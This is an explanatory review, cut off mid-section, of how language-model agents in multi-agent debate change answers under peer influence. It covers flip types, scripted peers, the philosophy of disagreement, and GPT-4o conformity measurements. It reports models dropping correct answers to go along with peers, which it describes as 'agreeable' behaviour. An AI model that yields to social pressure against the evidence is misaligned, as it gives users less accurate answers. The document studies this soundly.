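# Conformity and answer flipping among language models in multi-agent debate

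## Multi-agent debate and what counts as a flip

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question separately, read one another's answers, and answer again for one or more rounds. Researchers proposed it to make existing models' answers more accurate. Copies of a model make different mistakes, so a copy that reads another's working may notice an error in its own. But a model can also drop a correct answer after reading a wrong one. Researchers call this conformity, a term from social psychology, when the model switches because the others hold that answer and it would otherwise have kept its own.

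Suppose five copies of one model receive a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B. Answering separately, two copies choose B and three choose D. Each copy then reads what the other four wrote. One of the two that chose B switches to D, writing that the others make a good case. The majority for D grows from 3–2 to 4–1. The group's answer is still wrong, but it now looks better supported, even though the fourth vote for D came from reading the first three.

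That example is hypothetical, but Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same arrangement in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, using five copies of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The five first answers differed on 1,048 of 4,900 exam-style questions, about one in five, even though the researchers had set the model's randomness setting to zero. Papers in this field call each participating copy an agent, the other participants its peers, and a change between an agent's first answer and a later one a flip.

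### How a debate runs

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, wrote the common version of the procedure down formally. There are $N$ agents, and agent $i$ runs a language model $l_i$. In round 0 every agent gets the question $q$ and nothing else, and produces a response that contains both an answer and the reasoning for it:

$$r_i^0 \sim l_i(q)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the response is a draw from the model's possible outputs, since the same input can produce different text on different occasions. In each later round $t$, the agent gets the question again, its own response from the round before, and the responses that all the other agents gave in the round before:

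$$r_i^t \sim l_i\big(q,\; r_i^{t-1},\; \{r_j^{t-1} : j \neq i\}\big)$$

The most common answer after the last round, $T$, becomes the group's answer. Wynn and colleagues set $T = 2$. In their prompt, they present the other agents' solutions as additional advice and tell the agent to examine those solutions and its own before giving an updated answer.

The formula includes the agent's own last response as an input, so an agent that meets disagreement sees its earlier argument alongside those of its peers. All agents update at once, using the previous round's messages, so two agents that disagree can swap answers, each persuaded by the argument the other has just abandoned.

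The round-0 answers are independent only in the sense that the agents have not communicated. Five copies of one model share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes. A three-to-two split among them is therefore much weaker evidence for the majority answer than the same split among five people who had studied the question separately.

"Standard procedure" here means the most common one. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies describing 151 versions of debate and found no agreed definition. In 72.2% of the versions every agent reads every other agent, in 86.1% the agents receive one another's messages word for word, and in 81.5% all the agents run the same underlying model. Of the 97 versions that specify how the group reaches its final answer, 46.4% use a majority vote; others wait for unanimity or score the candidate answers.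 In 42.4% of the versions the agents take turns, so an early speaker can influence the rest. Motger and colleagues think researchers settled on the usual pattern by convention, with few systematic comparisons to support it.

Papers on multi-agent debate number rounds differently. Du and colleagues, whose paper made the method popular, label the agents' independent first answers round 1 in their illustrations, while Wynn and colleagues label them round 0. A "two-round" debate can therefore mean one exchange of answers or two.

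### What Du and colleagues proposed

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, first posted their proposal in May 2023. They took the idea partly from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, and their aim was practical: a method that works on any model through its ordinary text interface, with no retraining. (An older proposal, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues published in 2018 as "AI safety via debate", shares the name but is a different thing. There, AI systems argue before a human judge, who decides.)

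Du and colleagues ran most of their experiments with three copies of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and two rounds of debate. On grade-school math problems, a single copy got 77% right, a majority vote among three separate answers got 81%, and debate got 85%. On a broad exam of factual knowledge, the figures were 63.9%, 67.0% and 71.1%. The researchers concluded that debate makes answers more accurate, and that it does more than spread a correct answer one agent already had, because some groups whose members all started out wrong still finished right. Debate beat the vote on each task, but by about four points on these two, and each figure has a margin of error of roughly four points.

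The same paper gave an early description of the problem. Du and colleagues called their agents "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. When asked about obscure biographical facts, the agents gave different answers at first but quickly settled on one, which was not necessarily correct. The agents took longer to agree when the prompt presented the others' opinions as advice than when it told them to base their answers on those opinions, and on the mathematics problems the longer debates ended in better answers.

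Later work has questioned the central claim. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, found that the debate systems of that year did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as sampling several lines of reasoning and combining the results, although some improved a good deal after tuning. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, blamed the instructions, because agents told to reach consensus tend to discard informative disagreement too early. This dispute led researchers to examine which individual answers debate changes, and in which direction.

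### Three kinds of flip

An example from Du and colleagues shows why counting flips is not enough. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent first answered 225. After reading its peer's correct solution, it got the rubies right but the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. After another round, it answered 595. The agent flipped twice, but only the second flip changed its answer from wrong to right.

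For questions with a known answer there are three possibilities. A harmful flip goes from the correct answer to a wrong one. A beneficial flip goes from a wrong answer to the correct one. The remaining kind goes from one wrong answer to another, like the step from 225 to 560. If $n$ answers include $h$ harmful flips, $b$ beneficial flips and $w$ flips between wrong answers, the flip rate and the change in accuracy are

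$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{h + b + w}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b - h}{n}.$$

The flip rate counts every changed answer, while the change in accuracy subtracts right-to-wrong flips from wrong-to-right flips and ignores flips from one wrong answer to another. Ten flips in a hundred answers can therefore raise accuracy by ten points, lower it by ten points, or leave it unchanged.

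In practice the three kinds of flip occur in similar numbers. Hao and colleagues isolated 960 cases in which a GPT-4o agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing only which options its peers had chosen, although the same agent had kept its first answer when it reconsidered without peers. Of these, 349 were corrections, 295 were new errors and 316 were moves from one wrong answer to another. A reader given only the total would think GPT-4o very easily led, and one given only the net gain of 54 correct answers would think hardly anything had happened.

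The balance between harmful and beneficial flips also depends on how often the agents start out right, because an agent must be right to make a harmful flip and wrong to make a beneficial one. Hao and colleagues tested peer influence on the questions where the five copies had disagreed, which are the harder ones, and only 36.9% of the first answers were right. Wrong answers therefore outnumbered right ones by about 1.7 to one, so a surplus of beneficial flips in such a sample partly reflects the greater number of chances to make them. In Wynn and colleagues' debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, harmful flips outnumbered beneficial ones, though they counted every change and not only those that followed a peer.

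Flips away from the correct answer and flips toward it need separate denominators. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, first have each model answer alone, then sort the questions by whether it got them right. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. A model that never changes its answers scores perfectly on resistance and zero on receptivity, a difference that a single flip rate would not show.

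Classifying flips by correctness raises two further problems. Wynn and colleagues, like many others, sort answers into four transitions according to whether each was correct before and after. This puts an agent that keeps its wrong answer in the same category as one that switches to a different wrong answer, so flips between wrong answers aren't counted. The second problem is that some questions have no reference answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 questions, including 700 without one, many of them about values and policy. A flip on one of these 700 still shows that a peer had influence, but it can't be classified as harmful or beneficial.

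### Live peers and scripted peers

Solomon Asch's experiments in the early 1950s gave conformity its modern meaning. A participant sat in a group whose other members were secretly working for the experimenter. The group compared the lengths of lines, a task people rarely get wrong when alone, and each member answered aloud. On some trials, called critical trials, the other members all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them on about 32% of critical trials, the figure that *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses as its human baseline.

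Many tests of language models copy this design using scripted peers, whose messages the experimenter writes and attributes to other participants. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the model sees a list of seven participants who have all chosen the same answer, such as C, and must reply with a single letter. Hussain and Nielbo tell each of 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that several peer models agree on an answer other than its own. In their strongest condition, four peers all give the wrong answer. In live debate, by contrast, the peers are running models that generate their own answers.

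Scripted peers let the experimenter decide how many peers are wrong, put exactly the same pressure on every model, and stage a unanimous wrong majority as often as necessary. But the peers' mistakes are then unconnected to the model's own. Hussain and Nielbo spread the scripted wrong answer evenly over the available options, so their peers sometimes insist on an option that no competent model would pick. A live peer, particularly a copy of the same model, tends to be wrong in a way the tested model finds plausible. It also argues for its answer and may change sides in the next round. I expect scripted results to understate the influence of a shared misconception and overstate how often a model faces unanimous opposition, but both are guesses.

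 Scripted tests cannot show how often a united wrong front would form by itself.

The two methods can give different results for the same model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes a search inside Llama agents for traces of the reasoning behind an answer they had just given up. The traces were almost absent after scripted pressure but clearly present after free debate, although the agents could see their own earlier answer in both cases.

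Asch's 32% is also a loose comparison because his participants had not announced an answer before they heard the group, and the group gave no reasons, whereas a debating agent sees its own earlier answer and everyone's arguments. The pattern of yielding can also differ from that in human studies, which would lead one to expect a lone dissenter to be among the most likely to give way. Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, had groups of five GPT-3.5 agents discuss survey questions about international relations, and asked each agent privately for its opinion before and after. Agents who stood alone against four changed their opinion 53% of the time. Where the group split three, one and one, the two agents in the minority changed theirs 76% of the time.

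### The question sets

Five collections of questions recur in these experiments, and their formats affect what a flip can mean.

- MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question.
- GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists; its most selective subset, GPQA-Diamond, has 198.
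- SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions with no options, so the model has to produce the name, date or number itself.
- GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps and end in a number.

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and its lucky guesses count as correct first answers. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that such guesses make up roughly 12% of their models' correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. When a model abandons a lucky guess under pressure, this counts as a harmful flip even though the model never knew the answer.

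## When a peer's disagreement is a reason to change an answer

A model that makes a harmful flip may still have responded sensibly to what it read. A person whose two equally capable colleagues both reach a different result has good reason to doubt her own, even though the colleagues are sometimes wrong. A count of harmful flips therefore can't show by itself that models change their answers too easily. Showing that also requires a standard for how much a disagreement should shift someone's view, and philosophers have debated such standards for decades.

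### Two diners and one bill

The usual example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five people split a restaurant bill evenly. Two of them work out the share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more than the other tonight. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely. Philosophers call moving toward a disagreeing peer's belief "conciliation".

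Here, "peer" means an epistemic peer, usually defined as someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at judging it. Papers on multi-agent debate use the word more loosely, for any other participant. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, used a simpler test, under which someone is your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

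That test leads to the equal weight view, which Elga defended. When an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, supposing that such a disagreement arose. For the two diners, that means 50%. The rule also covers unequal advisers, so if you would have expected to be right in 80% of such disagreements, you should be 80% confident now.

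Elga's main argument imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she would conclude that she was right about seventy times and is therefore the better judge, although she has learned only that they disagree. Elga finds this absurd even if she really is the better judge.

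The equal weight view doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. Suppose the second diner announces a share of 450 dollars, which is more than the whole bill. Elga and Christensen both let the first diner dismiss this answer. Elga argues that, before doing the sum, the first diner would have expected the second to be the one in error if the second's answer struck her as insane. Christensen argues that checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second diner has evidently not made that check.

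High confidence alone does not justify keeping an answer when a peer disagrees. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, where each ticket's number is the sum of three figures printed on it. A man adds the figures on his friend's ticket, gets a losing number, and remains almost certain that the ticket lost. His friend then adds them herself and says she has won. One of them has made a mistake, and he has no reason to think it was her, so he should become much less confident.

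Behind these verdicts lies what philosophers call the independence requirement. To decide who has probably made the mistake, a person must set aside her own reasoning about the disputed question. The diner can't argue that the answer is 43, that her friend said 45, and that her friend must therefore have slipped. She can point out that her friend often forgets to carry a digit, because she knew that before the bill arrived. (This requirement is separate from the independence of peers, which concerns whether their errors are related to each other and to one's own.)

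### Whether being right breaks the tie

Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, denied that the two sides of such a dispute are in the same position. If they have the same evidence and one has read it correctly, that person may keep her belief, and the other should change. Elga called this the right reasons view. Kelly supported it by comparing two imaginary worlds with identical arguments about a philosophical puzzle. In one world the experts split evenly, and in the other they all happen to favour the same side. Kelly saw no reason for a student in the divided world to be less confident than one in the unanimous world, who can already see that reasonable people might have disagreed.

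Christensen replied that everyone knows they could be mistaken, but an actual disagreement makes it more probable that they are. He also changed the restaurant example so that the diner who got 43 learns that seventeen expert mental calculators all got 45. It would be grossly irrational for her to stay as confident as before, even if 43 is correct.

Kelly had given up the strongest form of his position by 2010. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly, 2010) describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom wrongly call it unsound. Kelly accepts that the mathematician should now be less sure of the conjecture than right after finishing the proof.

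Kelly still rejected the equal weight view, because it lets opinions override the evidence they were based on. If the evidence supports a 20% probability for a claim, and one person reads it correctly while another arrives at 80%, equal weight moves both to 50%, and would do so whatever the evidence supported. In his other example, the evidence supports only 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, that belief is now reasonable, although neither person had a good reason for it. Two models that confirm a shared mistake in a debate are in much the same situation.

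Under Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, both the original evidence and the opinions count. A few dissenters may matter little when the evidence is strong, but a large number of independent ones can outweigh it. In *What should we do when we disagree?*, Lackey (2010) also took a position between the extremes, in which how much a person should change their view depends on how well justified their initial confidence was.

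These positions differ on whether a model that drops a correct answer has made a mistake. Under the right reasons view, it has if it had read the evidence correctly, no matter who disagreed, while under the equal weight view it may have responded as it should. The right reasons view is also harder to apply than it looks, because a model that reached the correct answer by a lucky guess has no reasons to support it.

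### Disagreement as evidence about oneself

Because both diners have seen the same total, the second diner's answer is evidence about the first diner's arithmetic, not new information about the bill. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged the evidence one already has.

Such evidence can also come from sources other than people. Christensen imagines a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dose and then learns that she was earlier given a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she must have someone check the dose before handing over the prescription. This holds even if she is in the 1% and the dose is correct, because she can't tell that by her own reasoning.

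Higher-order evidence can mislead, so a person who follows it will sometimes abandon a correct answer. Conversely, a beneficial flip can be unreasonable, because a model that always adopts the last answer it was shown will sometimes end up with the correct one without weighing any evidence.

Peers in a debate usually send their working as well as their answers, which can give a model another reason to change its answer. If the working exposes a step that the model missed, the model has found its mistake, and its opinion of the peer hardly matters. Elga's rule is for the remaining cases, where one doesn't know the adviser's reasoning or finds it unconvincing. Kelly compares exchanging reasons to opening up two thermometers that disagree, which sometimes shows which one is faulty.

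### When many peers count as one

Elga accepts that if 99 people you regard as peers independently reach a different answer, their view should far outweigh yours. He relies on a result, usually credited to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong. Elga adds in a note that the full rule must account for how independently the peers reached their conclusions.

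Kelly writes more bluntly that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence." His example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that colleagues of his generation trained at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that those trained at Harvard mostly rejected. Cohen did not think the students had each reached their views independently. A student who believes something because her teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own belief.

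Peers can lack independence even if they have never influenced one another. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if you know two people will respond to the evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, not two. Zach Barnett's *Belief dependence* (2019) tests for independence by predictability, so if you can be certain in advance that twenty thinkers will agree, their shared belief counts for no more than the belief of one of them alone. This applies directly to copies of a model, which may answer alike without ever having communicated.

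Philosophers dispute how to define the dependence that matters. Jennifer Lackey argued in a 2013 chapter that it is hard to say which kind of dependence should make additional believers count for nothing. People who talk to each other, read the same books or had the same teacher all depend on one another to some degree, but most still exercise some judgment of their own. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* adds that neither side of a related dispute had estimated how much damage dependence does, and uses Condorcet-type theorems to estimate it.

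### Why model debate suits the question

Real disagreements seldom meet the conditions that the philosophers' examples assume. People rarely write down what they believed before they talked, they have seen different evidence, and often nobody can settle who was right. Multi-agent debate meets most of the assumed conditions by design. Each agent commits to an answer in round 0, all agents receive the same question, and the question set includes correct answers. Researchers can measure each model's accuracy on thousands of similar questions, which gives them the track record that Christensen had to stipulate for his diners. When researchers script the peers, they also choose how many dissent and how often the dissenters are right.

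Researchers can run the same model again on the same question without the dissenters, which they can't do with a person who has already heard a peer's answer.

The equal weight view is also easiest to apply to questions like those on exams. Elga contrasts a multiplication problem with a dispute about abortion between two friends, Ann and Beth, who have already disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to treat Beth as a peer. Questions about values and policy, like those in Batra and colleagues' set, are closer to Ann and Beth's dispute than to the restaurant bill, and philosophers' theories give less guidance on what a model should do with them.

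### The update for a four-option question

Kelly remarks that another person's judgment counts as evidence for the same reason that the colour of litmus paper does: the two tend to go together with the facts. That makes it possible to calculate how far a peer's answer should move a model. Suppose a question has four options, the model has answered B, and one or more peers have answered D. Each peer is right with probability $r$, and when a peer is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options, so that each gets probability

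$$e = \frac{1-r}{3}.$$

A peer answers D with probability $r$ if D is correct and with probability $e$ if B is correct. An answer of D from that peer therefore multiplies the odds of D against B by $r/e$. If the peer is right 70% of the time and its errors are split evenly among three wrong options, $e$ is 10% and the multiplier is 7.

Let $c$ be the model's confidence in B before it sees any peers. It spreads the rest evenly, so each other option starts at $w = (1-c)/3$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies each option's starting probability by the chance that the peers would have answered as they did if that option were correct, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If $m$ independent peers all answer D, then

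$$P(\text{B is correct}) = \frac{c\,e^m}{c\,e^m + w\,r^m + 2\,w\,e^m}.$$

The last term in the denominator covers the two options that nobody chose.

When a model is as reliable as its peers, with $c$ and $r$ both 70%, and one peer dissents, B gets $0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.07$ and D gets $0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$. Each unchosen option gets 0.01. The total is 0.16, so B and D tie at about 44% each. The model then has no reason to prefer either its own answer or the peer's, which is what the equal weight view implies. If two independent peers both choose D, B gets 0.007 and D gets 0.049, and the probability of B falls to about 12%.

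Now suppose the model is 98% sure of B, perhaps because it could check the answer by substituting it back into an equation, while the peers are still right 70% of the time. Its starting odds for B over D are 147 to 1. Two independent dissenters divide those odds by 49, leaving 3 to 1 in favour of B. The model should therefore keep its answer against two dissenters, but three would be enough to justify switching to D.

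| Confidence in B at the start | Peers who answer D | Probability of B afterwards | Probability of D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | one | 44% | 44% |
| 70% | two, independent | 12% | 84% |
| 98% | two, independent | 74% | 25% |
| 98% | three, independent | 30% | 70% |
| 98% | four, independent | 6% | 94% |
| 98% | four exact copies of one peer | 94% | 4% |

In the last row, the peers always give the same answer as one another, so their four votes together multiply the odds by 7 only once. The model should change its answer when four independent peers disagree with it but keep it when the four are copies, although it sees the same four votes in both cases. Partial dependence gives a probability in between: if three of the four peers repeat the first one's answer half of the time and otherwise answer for themselves, the probability of B is 84%.

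The table also shows why a flip is a coarse measure. A model that starts at 98% confidence and meets two dissenters should lose about 24 points, a substantial drop, but keep its answer.

This result depends partly on the assumption that errors spread evenly. On many questions, one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. If B and D are the only serious candidates, so that all the doubt and errors fall on these two, each peer multiplies the odds by about 2.3 instead of 7. The 70% model facing two dissenters should then give its own answer a probability of 30% instead of 12%, so it should still switch, but with much less confidence.

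### What follows for models that give way

Scripted tests of resistance present the model with peers who are always wrong. Suppose a model and its two peers each answer four-option questions correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. When both peers agree on an answer that differs from the model's, they are right in about 84% of cases and the model is right in about 12%. A resistance test uses only cases from that 12%. A model that can't tell it is in such a test and always yields will score zero, even though yielding is the better policy with honest peers. Yielding to scripted wrong peers is therefore not irrational in itself.

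The peers' scripted answers can also be a reason for the model to keep its own. When Hussain and Nielbo's peers insist on a plainly implausible option, their answer is like the 450-dollar share of the restaurant bill, and Elga's, Christensen's and Kelly's views all justify the model in ignoring it.

For this calculation, the most important difference between models and the two diners is that a model's peers are often copies of itself, and for copies the last row of the table is a better guide than the row above it. But a dissenting copy is also a sign that the model may be overconfident, because the same system has answered the same question differently. If a model's copies split three to two on a question, the model has little reason to be 98% sure of its answer.

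Diners also know each other's records, whereas a debating model usually reads only that other agents gave these answers, so it has to guess at $r$. This matters because the answer of a peer who picks at random should not move the model at all. Accuracy also tends to be low on the questions where agents disagree. Christensen observes that disagreement is common when evidence is thin or people are bad at judging it, and Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o copies fit this, since little more than a third of their first answers were right on the questions that divided them. On a four-option question, a peer with that record multiplies the odds by less than 2. When a model knows almost nothing about its peers, Christensen would advise it to give their disagreement substantial weight unless it has reason to think it is much less error-prone than they are. A strong model in a mixed group may have such a reason,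 but it can use it only if something in the prompt or in the peers' writing shows which of them are weak.

Wynn and colleagues prompt models for an updated answer, whereas nobody asks the diner in the restaurant example for one. This adds pressure to change the answer, since the word "updated" may suggest that the first answer was wrong or that the model should go along with the others. If a model flips because of the instruction, it is obeying the prompt, and the flip should not be read as a judgment about how reliable its peers are.

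Finally, the calculation assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated or measured confidence closely matches the share of its answers that turn out correct. Suppose a model reports 98% confidence on answers of which only 80% are correct. Against two independent peers, its true chance of being right is 19%, not 74%, and holding firm is an error. Researchers can measure calibration from the model's record on other questions, without using its reasoning on the disputed one, so calibration also meets the independence requirement. The peers' confidence counts in the same way. If a single dissenter is also 98% sure and has an equally good record, the two answers tie again at just under 50% each.

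Principled steadfastness means keeping an answer because the evidence for it outweighs the evidence from peers' disagreement. It requires either well-calibrated high confidence on the question or a specific reason to discount the peers, such as a common source, a poor record or an absurd answer. A model that has neither should change its answer when two apparently independent peers with records like its own disagree with it, even if an experimenter scripted both to be wrong.

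## Telling peer influence from instability and correction

The question of whether a model should give way to its peers applies only to answer changes that the peers caused. Language models often change an answer when merely asked to think again, and in a debate transcript that change looks just like conformity.

### One first answer, three second answers

Hao and colleagues separated peer influence from the changes an agent makes when it reconsiders alone by running the second turn of a debate three times from the same first answer. In the first run, the prompt gives the agent the question, the options and its first answer, and asks it to reconsider. The second run adds the answers of the other four agents, and the third also adds their reasoning. The prompts are otherwise worded the same, and none mentions a majority or how reliable the peers are. If an agent keeps B when it reconsiders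 alone but moves to D when it also sees the list of answers, the list is the likely cause.

The main experiment used 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each pair went through all three runs.

The answer still changed in 1,923 of the 5,200 pairs (37.0%) when the prompt included no peers. The temperature was zero, so random sampling explains little of this. But the second prompt, unlike the first, shows the agent its earlier answer without the reasoning and asks it to reconsider, which may act as a hint that the answer was wrong.

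When the agents saw their peers' answers, 46.9% changed. Taken alone, that figure suggests that peers sway GPT-4o on nearly half of these questions. Subtracting the no-peer figure leaves about 10 points, which suggests that they hardly sway it. The subtraction is misleading, because peers can also keep an agent from changing. An agent that changes in both runs, or in neither, cancels out, and what remains is a difference between two groups:

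$$46.9\% - 37.0\% = (\text{changed only with peers}) - (\text{changed only alone}).$$

To count the first group directly, Hao and colleagues look only at agents that kept their first answer when they reconsidered alone. The strict-conformity rate is the share of these that adopt a peer's answer after seeing what the peers chose. If $a_0$ is the first answer, $a_{\text{alone}}$ the answer without peers and $a_{\text{peers}}$ the answer after seeing the peers' choices, then

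$$\text{strict conformity} = \frac{\#\{a_{\text{alone}} = a_0,\ a_{\text{peers}} \neq a_0,\ a_{\text{peers}} \text{ is a peer's answer}\}}{\#\{a_{\text{alone}} = a_0\}} = \frac{960}{3277} = 29.3\%.$$

The denominator is the 5,200 pairs minus the 1,923 in which the agent changed its answer when alone. The 960 adoptions are 18.5% of all pairs, well above the 10 points that subtraction gives. For both figures to be right, the agent must have changed its answer when alone but kept it when it saw its peers' answers in at least 8.6% of all pairs, or about 450. Perhaps an agent is less likely to drop an answer when it sees that another agent chose it too.

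The three runs together sort the pairs as follows.

| What the GPT-4o agent did | Pairs | Share of 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Stable alone, adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after also seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Stable | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other | 143 | 2.8% |

Only about a third of the answers were stable throughout. More agents changed their answers without any peers than because of what peers chose. The 487 cases in the third row show that some agents keep their answer when they see only a list of answers but change it when they see arguments. Hao and colleagues needed a separate experiment with one scripted peer to examine what in the arguments causes the change.

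Among agents that began with the right answer, 501 adopted a peer's wrong answer when they saw the list. But 206 of those agents had also abandoned the right answer in the no-peer run, when they reconsidered alone, which leaves 295 cases of harmful conformity. Without this control, the count would have been 70% higher.

Wrong answers were also much less stable than right ones. In the no-peer run, about 45% of the wrong first answers changed, compared with about 24% of the right ones. So some of the apparent yielding on these questions is probably a model guessing again because it doesn't know the answer. The agents' stated confidence hardly predicted which answers would change. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents that changed their answers without peers had reported an average confidence of 96.4, compared with 97.4 for those that didn't.

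### How far to trust the strict rate

The strict rate leaves out some real conformity, which is why Hao and colleagues call their measure conservative. It excludes another 1,181 pairs in which the agent changed its answer when alone and also took a peer's answer when it saw one. Some of those agents may have been following their peers, but no one can tell which, because they would have changed anyway.

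Excluding agents that changed their answers in the no-peer run can still leave conformity overcounted, because that run asks each agent again only once, and an agent that kept its answer then might change it the next time. Suppose, as an extreme, that every agent had a 37% chance of changing its answer each time it was asked again. Then 37% of the agents that kept their answers in the no-peer run would change them the next time even if they saw no peers, and any new answer that happened to match a peer's would count as conformity.

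The real error is probably far smaller. Hao and colleagues checked this on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions in the first version of the paper, posted at the start of June 2026. Raising GPT-4o's randomness setting from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that changed with no peers from 39% to 47%, but the strict-conformity rate stayed between 26% and 29%. If chance changes made up most of the strict rate, it should have risen too. Rewording the prompts did lower both figures by four to five points, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

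Instability varies much more from model to model. The first version also has results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-Plus on the MMLU-Pro questions that divided copies of each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% of its answers without peers, and its strict-conformity rate was 22%. Qwen-Plus changed 74% of its answers without peers and only 48% after seeing its peers' answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second would give Qwen-Plus a peer influence of minus 26 points, yet among the quarter of its answers that were stable without peers, 39% moved to a peer's answer. The rates can't be used to rank the three models, because each model was tested on a different set of questions. These two samples, at 705 and 1,685 pairs, are also smaller than GPT-4o's.

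### What the conforming agents moved to

Of the 3,277 agents that gave stable answers alone, 1,466 began with the right answer and 1,811 with a wrong one. In total, 960 adopted a peer's answer. Among those that began right, 295 (20.1%) made a harmful flip to a wrong answer. Among those that began wrong, 349 (19.3%) made a beneficial flip to the right answer and 316 (17.4%) switched to a different wrong one. By this measure, GPT-4o gave up right answers to its peers at about the same rate as it accepted corrections from them.

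The first version of the paper called strict conformity "predominantly harmful", put the harmful share at 63.6%, and described harmful flips as moves from a correct answer to a wrong one. But 63.6% of 960 is 611, which is the sum of the 295 harmful flips and the 316 moves between wrong answers. The first version had evidently counted every adoption that ended on a wrong answer as harmful, even when the agent was wrong to begin with. Its GPQA-Diamond results show the same thing, since they divide all 93 adoptions into 53 harmful and 40 beneficial, leaving none as moves between wrong answers.

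In the current version, from October 2026, Hao and colleagues report corrections, new errors and moves between wrong answers separately and no longer say that harm predominates. The count of 960 and the rate of 29.3% are unchanged, so the difference is in the classification. Hao and colleagues add that corrections exceed harmful adoptions in the GPT-4o experiment when at least one peer has the correct answer and the comparison accounts for how many peers support each answer. The first condition matters because an agent can't adopt a correct answer from its peers if none of them has it.

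Two other claims in the first version probably have the same fault. One is that GPT-4o loses about twice as many answers to instability as to harmful conformity. On GPQA-Diamond, at least, every change in the instability figures is also classed as an improvement or a deterioration. The other is that the harmful share was even higher for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (71%) and Qwen-Plus (77%). These percentages are better read as the share of adoptions that ended on a wrong answer, whether the original answer was right or wrong.

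Hao and colleagues took the GPT-4o agents that began wrong and were stable alone, and measured how many were right after seeing their peers' answers. The share rose with the number of correct peers, from 5.6% with the fewest to 14.0%, 61.2% and then 89.2%. Chance changes of mind would not produce such a steep rise, which is another reason to think that the strict rate mostly measures peer influence.

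The increase from 14.0% to 61.2% is roughly what we would expect if GPT-4o adopted whichever answer had the most support. Doing so corrects an agent when most of its peers are right, but keeps it on a wrong answer or moves it to a new wrong answer when they are wrong. This would be a sound policy if the peers were independent and fairly reliable, but these were copies of the agent and mostly wrong on these questions.

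### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They tested four open-weight models from 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions about science, logic, common misconceptions and other subjects. Each model first answered alone, without written reasoning. It then saw one-line statements from six scripted peers with ordinary first names, each naming an option without giving a reason. The prompt told the model it could keep or change its answer.

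Qu and colleagues arranged the peers' answers in three ways. In the mixed arrangement, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other two, all six peers gave the same answer, which was either the right one or a wrong one that the researchers drew at random from the wrong options. They measured the effect of unanimous peers against the mixed arrangement. In some runs, one peer also had a job title, but the figures here come from runs without one unless noted.

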